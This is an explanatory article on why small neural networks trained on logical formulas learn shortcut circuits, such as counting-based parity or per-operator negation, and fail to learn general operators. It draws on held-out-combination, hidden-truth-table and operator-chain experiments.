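# Why small neural networks learn shortcut circuits instead of general logical operators

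## What would it mean for a network to learn a logical operator?

Neural networks are programs that learn tasks from examples instead of written rules. Logic is convenient for studying how they learn, because it has few rules and anyone can check the answers. Small networks trained on logical formulas are usually accurate on new formulas of the same kind, but many fail when a formula combines the same symbols in a way that the training examples never did.

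A common explanation is that training has produced a *shortcut circuit*, an internal computation that gives right answers on the training distribution (the pool from which the training examples come) but does not carry out the intended operation in general. The researchers hoped for a *general operator*, one internal computation that applies a logical operation correctly to any valid argument, in any combination and notation.

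### Operators and composition

A logical operator takes one or more truth values and returns a truth value. There are only two truth values, 1 for true and 0 for false, so a short table can list an operator's output for every possible input.

| a | b | NOT a | a AND b | a OR b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

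XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of its two arguments is true. NOT has the simplest arithmetic of the four operators, since it turns x into 1 − x.

An operator's truth table gives its output based only on the values of its inputs, regardless of where those values came from. NOT turns a 1 into a 0 whether that 1 is the value of a single variable or of a formula forty symbols long. This makes composition possible, which means using one operator's output as another's input. For example, when a is 1 and b is 0, a OR b is 1, so NOT (a OR b) is 0.

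According to the principle of compositionality in linguistics and philosophy, the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that this principle alone rules out almost nothing, since even a scheme that treats every expression as a single part with its own meaning satisfies it. So it matters a good deal which parts a network uses.

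### Inside a small transformer

Most of the recent experiments use a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its input is a sequence of symbols, or tokens. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a stack of layers revises these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it.

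A layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give each token it can draw on, then takes a weighted average of their information. The *feed-forward* part works on each position separately. For NOT (a OR b), attention could bring the values of a and b to the position of the OR symbol, and the feed-forward part could turn them into the value of a OR b. A later layer could do the same for NOT. After the last layer, a final step converts the vectors into a prediction.

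"Small" has no fixed definition. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, has 96. The model that Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained for *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* has six layers for reading a formula, six for writing an answer, and about 1.8 million weights (adjustable numbers).

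Those weights start out random. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and the training program computes a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent. Langedijk and colleagues ran 200,000 steps, with 512 formulas in each. The loss depends only on the outputs for the training examples, not on whether the network has learned an operator. Two networks with the same outputs on those examples therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways.

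A *circuit* is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, then pruned everything that a particular task did not need. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit left after pruning has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark.

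To check that they had found the right components, the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit's own nodes instead, performance collapsed. In an ordinary model, without the forced zeros, the circuits for the same tasks were roughly 16 times larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight in such a model can take part in many circuits. A network that computes NOT in general may therefore have no separate part that does only that.

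### Two networks that pass the same test

Suppose the training formulas use the variables a and b with NOT, AND and OR. Each example gives values for a and b, and the network must compute the value of the formula. OR and NOT both appear often, but NOT appears only in front of a, b and (a AND b).

Two different networks could fit these examples perfectly. The *table network* stores a separate answer for each of NOT a, NOT b and NOT (a AND b). The *operator network* works out the truth value of whatever follows NOT and subtracts it from 1.

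An ordinary test, or *in-distribution test*, uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. It might include (NOT (a AND b)) OR b, which was not in either network's training data. Both networks get it right because its NOT applies to a familiar argument and both can handle the OR. Testing them on more examples from the same source would not distinguish the two networks.

The formula NOT (a OR b), if left out of training, can distinguish a network that has learned the operators from one that has memorized a table of formulas. The operator network can compute OR and then apply NOT to the result. The table network has no entry for this formula, so its output depends on how its weights happen to handle an unfamiliar input. It might reuse the entry for the most similar formula, NOT (a AND b), or it might process the OR and ignore the NOT.

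| a | b | Correct value of NOT (a OR b) | Output if it reuses NOT (a AND b) | Output if it ignores NOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reusing the wrong entry still gives two right answers out of four, while ignoring the NOT gives none. Someone looking only at the score could mistake the first error for a half-learned NOT, so the pattern of errors is worth recording alongside the accuracy. Real networks fail in this way. Langedijk and colleagues found that transformers could not solve even NOT (a OR b) when their training data never placed NOT directly before OR.

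The table network did more than memorise its training data, since it answered (NOT (a AND b)) OR b correctly by combining two things it had stored. Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that gives correct answers outside its training set must be building them from parts of some kind, and that the useful question is whether its parts and rules are the intended ones. The table network's parts are too big, because it treats "NOT of an AND" as one unit and cannot take the NOT out and use it elsewhere.

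### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Researchers use the word "shortcut" for two different things, and the difference matters because only one of them implies an error.

The statistical sense of "shortcut" comes from work on image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and position fit the training data equally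 well, so only the experimenters' expectations made shape the intended rule.

A *statistical shortcut* is a solution that relies on a regularity in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. The table network relies on the fact that NOT never appears before an OR in its training data.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" to mean a *computational shortcut*, a solution that takes far fewer sequential steps than the obvious step-by-step procedure. For example, parity is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. The obvious procedure reads the string one bit at a time and flips a stored bit at every 1, so a string of length T takes T sequential steps. A transformer can compute parity in a single layer, where attention adds up all the bits at once and the feed-forward part determines whether the total is odd.

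Liu and colleagues formally define a computational shortcut as a series of networks, one for each input length T, whose depth grows more slowly than T (depth ≤ o(T)). Each network must reproduce the step-by-step process exactly on every input of its length, so a computational shortcut is correct by definition, even though it skips steps. But the definition does not require any single network to be correct at all lengths, and the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues obtained by training did badly on lengths absent from the training data. A shallow solution counts as a shortcut circuit only if it fails in some such way.

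### Three tests of generality

Researchers need an *out-of-distribution test* to tell an operator from a shortcut by behaviour alone. The examples in such a test come from a different source than the training examples. Hupkes and colleagues describe five tests of compositional behaviour, and three apply directly to logical operators.

- **Held-out combinations.** The experimenter removes a pairing of known parts from training and uses it only for testing. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat", and a network with a general NOT should likewise manage NOT (a OR b). The test is fair only if training covers both parts thoroughly on their own. Hupkes and colleagues call the ability *systematicity*.
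- **Greater length.** The test inputs are longer than any in training. Success is *length generalisation*, or *productivity* in the linguistic literature.
- **Changed format.** The symbols, names, order or notation change while the logical content stays the same. The corresponding term is *substitutivity*, after the principle that swapping a word for its synonym should leave the meaning of a sentence alone.

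A circuit can look sensible but fail on longer inputs. Gao and colleagues also traced how one of their models decides whether a Python list is nested inside another, which determines how many brackets it must close. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text instead of counting open brackets, so the average shrinks as the text grows. The researchers predicted from this that long lists would make the model misjudge nesting, and their tests confirmed it. Similarly capable models without the forced zeros had the same weakness.

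The format of the formulas can matter just as much. In the dataset Langedijk and colleagues started from, the right-hand side of a formula was usually longer than the left. Mirroring the formulas cannot change their truth values, because every two-place operator in the dataset gives the same result when its arguments are swapped. Yet one transformer's score fell from 94.5% on the original formulas to 56.6% on the mirrored ones.

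A network can pass one of these tests and fail another, so saying that it "learned NOT" means little without specifying which tests it passed. Even if it passes all of them, the tests cover a finite number of cases, while a general operator must work in every case. This is one reason to look inside the network as well.

### Why researchers use small networks

The main advantage of artificial data is control. Experimenters who generate every training formula themselves know for certain that NOT never preceded OR, which nobody could know about a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Artificial data also make the results easier to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues observe that with natural language, a model may fail only because the data did too little to favour learning the rule, and it may succeed through memorisation and rules of thumb.

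Researchers can also take small networks apart to study them, though even this is slow. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and they report difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Elhage and colleagues left the feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis, partly because they had much less success understanding those layers.

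Small networks are also easier to train repeatedly. This matters because training begins from random weights, and two runs on identical data can end with different solutions. In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška and colleagues (2018) trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, to apply lookup tables one after another. Only a very small fraction of the networks learned to compose the tables. The researchers could retrain from a single unsuccessful starting point 1,000 times to see how much the outcome varied. Langedijk and colleagues trained on seven datasets, each missing one pattern, and consider the same experiment unfeasible for large reasoning models.

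Failures in small networks do not settle whether large ones can learn a general rule. A failure shows only that a particular network did not learn the rule in a particular training run. Different data might have changed the result. In image recognition, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations, and that more data of the same kind did not fix this, while more diverse data could. Langedijk and colleagues suggest using small models to predict how large ones generalise, after checking that the two resemble each other internally, but they leave that check to future work. Large models also train on far more varied material and can write out intermediate steps before answering. In November 2026 one of them, Anthropic's Claude, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers dating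 from 1859, as Euronews reported in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

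## Do small networks apply an operator where training never showed it?

Small networks have done so in some controlled experiments but not in others. Transformers that had learned to use NOT in front of variables and several binary operators failed to use it in front of the one binary operator it had never preceded in training. However, smaller transformers have correctly inferred an entry of XOR's truth table that was missing from their training targets. The difference lies largely in whether the training data carried any information about the missing case.

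### Leaving one pattern out of the formulas

Langedijk and colleagues observed the failure on a harder task than computing a truth value. The network receives a formula and must write a *satisfying assignment*, a choice of values for the variables that makes the formula true. For (NOT a) AND (b OR c), a correct answer is a = 0, b = 1. The value of c no longer matters, so the network may leave c out. The formulas have up to five variables and 35 symbols, and their operators are NOT, AND, OR, XOR and IFF ("if and only if"), which is true when its two arguments are equal. Every operator comes before its arguments, which makes brackets unnecessary, so NOT (a OR b) becomes the sequence NOT, OR, a, b.

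The researchers trained on 800,000 formulas, each paired with one assignment from a conventional solver program. Their transformer, with about 1.8 million weights, then wrote a correct assignment for about 94% of new formulas. Its answers matched the solver's exactly for only 56% of new formulas and 58% of training formulas, so it had not memorised the solver's answers. However, for the average formula in the validation set, half of all complete assignments are correct, and when the outermost operator is OR, the network can satisfy one side and ignore the other.

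Seven further training sets each lacked one pattern. Four of the patterns concern what follows NOT: an AND, an OR, an XOR or the variable b. The others are an AND whose left argument starts with NOT, an AND applied to an XOR, and an IFF applied to a negated argument. For NOT before a binary operator, the researchers rewrote the affected formulas instead of deleting them, using these equivalences:

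- NOT (A OR B) is the same as (NOT A) AND (NOT B).
- NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B).
- NOT (A XOR B) is the same as A IFF B.

The rewriting kept the number of training formulas and their correct answers unchanged, so a network trained without NOT before OR still learned from formulas with the same meaning, written differently. Three other patterns had no such replacement, so the researchers removed the formulas containing them. Dropping NOT before b removed 47% of the original training data, and dropping IFF with a negated argument removed 49%.

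The main test used 8,301 short formulas generated from templates that make the pattern hard to avoid. One example is (NOT (a XOR c)) OR ((NOT e) AND e). Its right half can never be true, so the network has to deal with the NOT and the XOR. Networks trained on all patterns got at least 97.5% of the template formulas right, while random guessing would get 26%. The table gives each network's percentage of correct answers on formulas containing the pattern missing from its training data.

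| Pattern missing from training | Transformer | Transformer with tree positions | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT before OR | 18 | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| NOT before AND | 35 | 69 | 84 | 70 |
| NOT before XOR | 25 | 59 | 61 | 71 |
| NOT before b | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| AND with a negated left argument | 100 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| AND applied to XOR | 97 | 89 | 76 | 92 |
| IFF applied to a negated argument | 98 | 85 | 89 | 96 |

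The ordinary transformer scored 97% or more on four of the missing patterns and 35% or less on the other three, the only ones that combine NOT with an unfamiliar binary operator. Its accuracy did not change on formulas without the missing pattern, so it could still use both NOT and OR as long as they were not next to each other in that order.

To see what the failing networks did with the NOT, the researchers deleted it from each test formula and compared the answers. The ordinary transformer gave the same wrong answer with and without the NOT in 49% of cases for NOT before OR, 52% for NOT before AND and 64% for NOT before XOR. Ignoring the NOT in NOT (a OR b) is worse than guessing, which helps explain a score as low as 18%. Ignoring the NOT does not explain every error. About a third of the answers for NOT before OR were wrong but did change when the NOT was removed. The network may still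 have ignored the NOT in some of these cases, because it can switch from one solution of a OR b to another.

The other columns of the table show results for networks with more structure built into the part that reads the formula. With *tree positions*, a transformer receives each symbol's place in the formula's tree of operators and arguments, instead of its place in the sequence. The graph network goes further and passes information only between direct neighbours in that tree. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which updates an internal state as it reads. All three did much better than the ordinary transformer on NOT before AND and NOT before XOR. They were a little less accurate on ordinary test formulas, at 87% to 91%, so the gain did not come from learning the training task better.

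None of these networks correctly handled NOT before OR. Given NOT (a OR b), the transformer with tree positions answered a = 1, b = 0. Given NOT (e OR c), the graph network answered c = 1 and the LSTM answered e = 0. The LSTM's answer is incomplete because c must also be 0, but it would have been correct for NOT (e AND c). This kind of error is expected from a network that reuses its treatment of a familiar formula, but one example cannot establish that the LSTM does this.

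The scores on the three negation patterns probably differ partly because some patterns are easier to satisfy. Three of the four assignments to a and b satisfy NOT (a AND b), two satisfy NOT (a XOR b), and only one satisfies NOT (a OR b). A network that guessed at random would therefore score best on NOT before AND and worst on NOT before OR, as the ordinary transformer does. Comparisons along a row of the table avoid this problem, so the structured networks' advantage on NOT before AND is real. It is harder to say how much closer they came to a general NOT.

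Langedijk and colleagues conclude that their transformers need a specialised negation for every operator. The outputs also fit another explanation, that the network has a reusable way of flipping a truth value but fails to send it the right input when NOT and OR come together. Telling these apart would require looking at the internal computation, which the researchers did not do. The outputs do establish that the network had no working general operator. NOT transferred to an unfamiliar variable but failed to transfer to an unfamiliar operator, even though training had included it before every variable and before the three other binary operators.

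### Hiding one entry of XOR's truth table

The success comes from a 2026 experiment with cellular automata. A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. Under Rule 150, the next value is left XOR centre XOR right, which is the parity of the three bits. Three bits can form eight patterns, so the rule is a truth table with eight entries.

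A two-layer transformer received a row of 101 cells and had to predict the rows that followed. The researcher chose one of the eight patterns and excluded every cell that had it from the training loss at every timestep, so the network never received a target for that pattern.

XOR is an unusually good choice for this test because similar inputs have different outputs. Suppose the missing pattern is 101, for which the correct output is 0. The seven other patterns look like this:

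| Bits that differ from 101 | Patterns | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001, 111, 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 011, 000, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 010 | 1 |

Changing one bit always flips parity, so the three most similar patterns all have the wrong output. A method that fills the gap by copying similar cases must then go wrong. To see why, write the outputs as +1 and −1, let y be the correct output for the missing pattern, and let w(d) be the weight that the method gives to a pattern d bits away. The weighted vote of the seven known patterns is

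y × (−3w(1) + 3w(2) − w(3)).

A similarity-based method gives closer patterns at least as much weight as more distant ones, so w(1) is at least as large as w(2). The bracket is then zero or negative, so the vote is tied or wrong. Related proofs cover several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests. When the researcher ran the similarity-based methods, they all scored 0% on the missing entry. A transformer that gets this entry right must be doing something other than averaging over similar patterns.

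### How later errors reveal the missing entry

The network can learn about the missing entry because it predicts several rows, using each as the input for the next. Suppose again that 101 is missing and that the network outputs 1 for it instead of 0. The loss excludes that cell, so the mistake does not increase the loss in the first predicted row. In the second row, the wrong 1 is an input for three cells. Under XOR, a single wrong input always makes the output wrong, so a network that computes the visible entries correctly will get those three cells wrong. Some of them have visible patterns, so the loss includes their errors.

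This is enough to determine the missing entry, because with seven entries known, only two truth tables are possible, and they predict different second rows. The researcher also checked this with a solver that treats the skipped cells as unknowns and the visible cells as equations. A row had 12.5 unknown cells on average. One predicted row gave no equations about them, but two rows gave an average of 31.4, which determined every unknown in every sample.

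Gradient descent can use information in the data only if a small change in the weights changes the loss. The experiment tested this by varying what the network passes from one row to the next. In *soft unrolling*, it passes on a probability. If the network gives a skipped cell an 80% chance of being 1, the next prediction receives 0.8 as its input. A small weight change that turns 0.8 into 0.79 slightly changes the second row and therefore the loss, so the gradient gives the direction that lowers the loss. In *hard unrolling*, the network rounds the prediction first. Both 0.8 and 0.79 become 1, the second row stays the same, and the gradient that should correct the skipped cell disappears.

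For this comparison the researcher used Rule D, which computes each cell from five cells instead of three and so has 32 entries. Eight of them were hidden during training. Accuracy on the hidden entries was 96.7% with soft unrolling, 65.5% with hard unrolling, and 63.1% when training didn't feed predictions back. Always guessing the more common output would score 62.5%, so the last two versions had learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. The comparison shows that the gradient path matters. The argument that similarity must fail applies to Rule 150 but not to Rule D, which mixes XOR with AND and OR, so similarity can help somewhat.

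Soft values make recovery much more reliable, but networks sometimes succeed with rounding too. On Rule 30, another three-cell rule, the researcher used a form of rounding that passes 0 or 1 forward but lets an approximate gradient back through. For the six patterns on which a vote of the three nearest neighbours is wrong, 10 of 60 runs succeeded, and several of those reached 100%.

### How often it worked

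Success on Rule 150 depended heavily on the starting weights, which entry was missing and how long training lasted. The researcher ran ten random starting points for each missing entry and counted a run as successful if accuracy on that entry reached 70%. After 50 passes through the training data, only 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight entries. The researcher then trained for 220 passes with each of the other six entries missing, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Four of these entries succeeded in all ten runs, and the other two in three and four runs.

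A single missing bit has only two possible values, so a network could get it right half the time by luck. Two observations count against luck. The same six entries had gone from 0 successes in 60 runs to 47, and accuracy on the missing entry typically stayed near zero until accuracy on the supervised cells reached about 85%, then rose quickly. That delay makes sense if the network learns from later errors, because while it still gets many visible entries wrong, an error in the second row gives little information about its cause. Some unsuccessful runs settled on a different rule that fit the supervised cells, so a network has more options than the two truth tables a person would consider.

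The researcher explains the differences between rules by *constraint density*, meaning how much the visible cases reveal about the hidden ones. Five-cell rules with 24 visible and 8 hidden entries took 50 passes, whereas Rule 150, with 7 visible entries and 1 hidden, took 220. That comparison changes both the rule and the number of visible entries, so a cleaner one keeps the rule fixed and hides more entries. On Rule D, all ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 entries hidden, at an average accuracy of 99.8%. With 16 hidden, none succeeded and the average fell to 55.3%. On Rule G, another five-cell rule, 8 of 10 runs still succeeded with 28 entries hidden. The number of visible entries is therefore not enough to predict success, because entries constrain one another more in some rules than in others.

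Inspection of two networks that reached 100% on Rule 150 confirmed that they computed XOR. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activations, could identify a cell's left and right neighbours about 75% of the time after the first layer, compared with 52% at the input. It could read their XOR only 57% of the time after the first layer, but 98% after the second. The first layer therefore gathers information from neighbouring cells, and the second combines it. One neuron in the second layer had an average activation of 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0. Removing the second layer reduced accuracy to zero, and a polynomial fitted to the network's outputs had the structure of XOR, including the entry that training never supervised. Both networks were successful runs picked for inspection, so they show that a trained network can compute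 XOR, but not how often this happens.

### Chains of two operators

Filling in one row of a truth table is a different achievement from using an operator in a new combination. The same researcher ran another experiment that comes closer to the test with NOT and OR. It uses seven operators on whole numbers from 0 to 63, written as six bits: XOR, OR, AND, their negated forms NOR and NAND, and two shifts that move all the bits one place to the left or right. The network receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, where

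(a op₁ b) op₂ c = d.

The network is not told which two operators were used. It must identify both, write the intermediate result e = a op₁ b, and then apply the second operator to e and the new number u. Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. For each pair, the researcher trained networks of about 180,000 weights on the other 48 and tested them on the omitted pair. Each operator still appeared in both positions during training.

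Accuracy on the missing pair averaged 41.8% and ranged from 9.2% to 73.2%, while accuracy on familiar pairs was between 88% and 94%. XOR followed by OR was the easiest missing pair. Some of the hardest combined operators with similar truth tables, such as OR and AND, which are difficult to tell apart from a few numbers. Nearest neighbours and a simple feed-forward network scored 0% on every pair, and the best of the similarity-based methods averaged 4.3%. The transformers did more than match similar examples, but most were far from having general operators.

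The training examples contained enough information to handle the missing pair, but the transformer learned only some of it. The researcher wrote a program that estimated each operator's truth table from the training chains and then tried every pair. It scored between 99.2% and 100% on seven representative pairs, including some of the hardest. On OR followed by AND, the program scored 100% and the transformer scored 12.3%.

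To check which inputs the networks relied on, the researcher replaced one input number at a time with a random one and recorded whether the predicted operators changed. Replacing a or b changed the first operator in 62% to 74% of cases, and replacing c or d changed the second in 69% to 79%. Replacing u, which contains no information about either operator, changed them in at most 3% of cases. The four networks tested were thus using the right inputs for each operator. The test cannot show that they used those inputs correctly, and one of the four got only 30% of its missing pair right.

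These accuracies are also somewhat inflated because they come from each run's best checkpoint, the saved version of the network that scored highest on an evaluation set. The network may have been less accurate by the end of training. If the evaluation set included the missing pair, choosing a checkpoint this way also used information about a combination that was supposed to be unknown. The accuracies vary too widely between pairs for checkpoint selection to explain the differences, but the average of 41.8% is best read as an upper estimate for ordinary training.

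Accuracy depended heavily on the written intermediate results. When the researcher trained networks to name the two operators without computing anything, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% on XOR followed by OR, and from 55.3% to 14.5% on AND followed by a left shift. Replacing the operator names with arbitrary letters had no such consistent effect, so the benefit came from the calculation rather than from familiar symbols.

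### Why the results do not conflict

A transformer can represent these operations. A single transformer layer can provably compute any rule on three neighbouring bits exactly. Attention copies the two neighbours to the centre cell, and the feed-forward part has eight neurons, each of which responds to one of the eight possible patterns. Failure on NOT before OR is therefore probably not due to an inability to represent the operation. Comparing the training signals is more useful.

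In the automaton experiment, the network's output for the missing entry affects cells that the loss counts, so a wrong value raises the loss and gradient descent can correct it. In the formula experiment, no training answer depends on how the network handles NOT before OR, so ignoring the NOT there does not raise the loss. The rewritten formulas do not help, because nothing in the training data links (NOT a) AND (NOT b) to the equivalent formula with NOT before OR. A person who knows the equivalence can make that link, but making it would not lower the network's training loss.

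This explains why the transformers could fail, but not why they did. The loss also did not require correct answers for IFF with an unseen negated argument, yet the ordinary transformer scored 98% on those cases. Networks sometimes extend what they have learned to cases that the training data do not settle, presumably because they use the same weights for both. Langedijk and colleagues suggest one possible reason why AND is easier to extend in this way than NOT. A network can make A AND B true by making each part true, using whatever solution it already has for that part. Putting NOT before OR reverses the requirement, so both parts must be false. This can only be part of the explanation, because IFF does not simply require both parts to be true either.

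Even when the data determine the missing case, training still has to get that information into the weights. Hard unrolling used the same rule and visible entries as soft unrolling, but learned almost nothing about the hidden entries. The operator chains show a smaller gap of the same kind, with 41.8% average accuracy on pairs that a simple program could work out almost perfectly. A direct test of this explanation would change the formula task only by making a supervised answer depend on the network's own answer for NOT (a OR b). If the network still failed, the cause would be something about negation itself.

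Tests on a much broader set of combinations also support the importance of intermediate results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained three-layer transformers to apply sequences of functions to six letters. In one set of tests, each function was a random lookup table that replaces every letter with another, and the input named the functions to apply. Networks trained only on the final output scored exactly 0% on unseen sequences, even sequences of just two functions. Networks also trained on the intermediate outputs were almost perfect, provided that training and test used the functions in similar positions and contexts. Each intermediate output gives the network a direct target for a single function, while the final output reflects only the functions' combined effect.

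The same work identifies a way for a network to pass a test of new combinations without learning to combine functions. Two different sequences of functions can amount to the same overall function. For example, sorting a word's letters and then picking the most common one gives the same result as picking the most common one and then sorting. If one sequence is in training, a network can answer the other by treating it as a new name for a function it has already learned. When Pruthi and colleagues used ordinary text functions such as sorting and filtering, the accuracy of networks trained only on final outputs rose from about 0% to about 80% as the share of test sequences with an equivalent in training rose from none to all. This result depends on counting two sequences as equivalent even if they agree on only 1% of inputs. When the researchers required 95% agreement instead, networks scored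 84% on the test meant to have no equivalents in training, because many partial matches remained.

By this standard, NOT before OR should have been one of the easier cases, since the rewriting had put its equivalent, (NOT A) AND (NOT B), into the training data, but the transformers still failed on it. Pruthi and colleagues found such equivalences necessary but not sufficient for networks trained only on final outputs, and this is a clear case where they were not enough. Equivalences also make it harder to attribute the successful patterns to general operators. A IFF (NOT B) means the same as A XOR B, which was in training throughout, so a score of 98% on that pattern could partly reflect a function the transformers had already seen written another way.

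In some settings, a network fails even though its input contains the information it needs, because that information arrives only after training. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers trained on many small artificial languages. For each new language, the network receives 14 worked examples in its input and must answer new questions with its weights fixed. The examples show two functions, f, which reverses the order of its arguments, and g, which keeps it, both alone and combined in pairs. These examples fully determine the correct answers to longer chains.

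The transformer reproduced every example and answered chains of three f's perfectly, but it got none right for the alternating chain f, g, f and only 2.6% for g, f, g. When the researchers asked for the inner part and the outer step as two separate questions, it answered both correctly in 98.8% of cases for f, g, f and 100% for g, f, g. On f, g, f, four out of five of its wrong answers were the correct answer to f, f, f, as if the g were another f. The same network scored 95% on new rules that only paired familiar halves of rules in an unfamiliar way, against 96% on pairings it had practised. As with NOT before a new variable and NOT before a new operator, the network could easily put a new item into a familiar slot but had trouble passing the result of one operation to another.

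## What do the shortcut circuits compute?

Most of the shortcuts researchers have worked out replace a chain of steps with a total or an average over the whole input. Parity is the simplest example, and it is also part of several harder tasks.

### Parity by counting

The step-by-step rule for parity starts at even and flips at every 1, while a one-layer transformer can count the 1s instead. Attention gives equal weight to all the bits so far, which produces their average, and multiplying the average by the number of bits gives the count for the feed-forward part to look up. Here are both methods on the string 10110:

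| Position | Bit | State after flipping | Average so far | Count so far | Parity of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | odd | 1.00 | 1 | odd |
| 2 | 0 | odd | 0.50 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | even | 0.67 | 2 | even |
| 4 | 1 | odd | 0.75 | 3 | odd |
| 5 | 0 | odd | 0.60 | 3 | odd |

The methods give the same answer at every position, but they require a network to learn different things. The flipping rule has two cases, flipping on a 1 and doing nothing on a 0. The counting method needs a separate entry for every possible count. Liu and colleagues construct a version with four feed-forward neurons for each count, which together produce a signal only near that count. A 40-bit string has 41 possible counts, from 0 to 40, so this version needs 164 neurons.

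Suppose no training string has more than five 1s. The flipping rule still ends at even after six 1s and at odd after seven. The counting network has no neurons for totals of 6 or 7, so neither total produces a signal. The network therefore gives both strings the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them. A trained network might extend its table in some other way, but neighbouring counts have opposite parities, so the answer for the closest familiar count is unreliable.

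Liu and colleagues tested this prediction on networks trained with 40-bit strings in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. Such strings contain twenty 1s on average, and only about one in 900 contains ten or fewer. The test strings were the same length, but the frequency of 1s ranged from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the frequency moved away from 50%, while an LSTM's stayed at 100%. The transformers also made more errors on strings whose number of 1s was rarer in training.

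The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones, which the simple account does not predict. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the networks had to give the parity at every position, so low counts mostly appeared near the start of a training string. The networks may have learned to associate low counts only with those early positions. When the researchers added a random offset to the position numbers during training, accuracy on low counts improved significantly.

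Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. Unfamiliar position numbers were part of the cause, since adding random offsets or removing the position information helped, but neither change made the transformers perfect. A 128-bit string contains sixty-four 1s on average, more than any training string could hold, so a counting network should still fail on most strings of that length. Liu and colleagues did get transformers to generalise by having them write out each state and favour recent symbols. All of this evidence comes from the networks' answers, because the researchers did not examine the inside of the parity networks to find a counter.

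Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) later proved, in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, that no single one-layer transformer computes parity at every length. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues' one-layer parity network, because the feed-forward part of that network has to grow as the strings get longer.

The proof uses *average sensitivity*, the number of bits in a typical string that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity on n bits this is n, because flipping any bit changes the answer. In a one-layer transformer, each attention result is a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits, and the output depends on a fixed number of these sums. Comparing weighted sums is like counting a vote, where one flipped bit matters only if the result was close. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that this limits average sensitivity to √n, up to logarithmic factors. For a string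 of 10,000 bits, √n is 100, while parity has an average sensitivity of 10,000.

Two layers are enough in principle to compute parity at all lengths, though the known two-layer designs rely on unusual features, such as position information that depends on the total length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that does it with ordinary attention. A general solution therefore exists at a small fixed depth, but the eight-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained did not learn it.

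### From parity to other step-by-step processes

Parity is one example of a *semiautomaton*, a process with a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ. If the symbol at step t is σ_t, the new state is

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t).

The equation means that the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. For parity, Q contains "even" and "odd", Σ contains 0 and 1, and δ flips the state when the symbol is 1. An *automaton* adds a rule that assigns an output to each state.

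Liu and colleagues asked how many layers a transformer needs to reproduce such a process over T steps. One layer per step always works, but a shortcut must have depth o(T), meaning that its depth grows more slowly than T. This condition also admits impractical networks that store the answer to every possible input in a few layers. For 40-bit strings, such a network would have to store about a trillion answers. The researchers therefore concentrated on shortcuts whose width, the number of units working side by side, grows at most polynomially with T.

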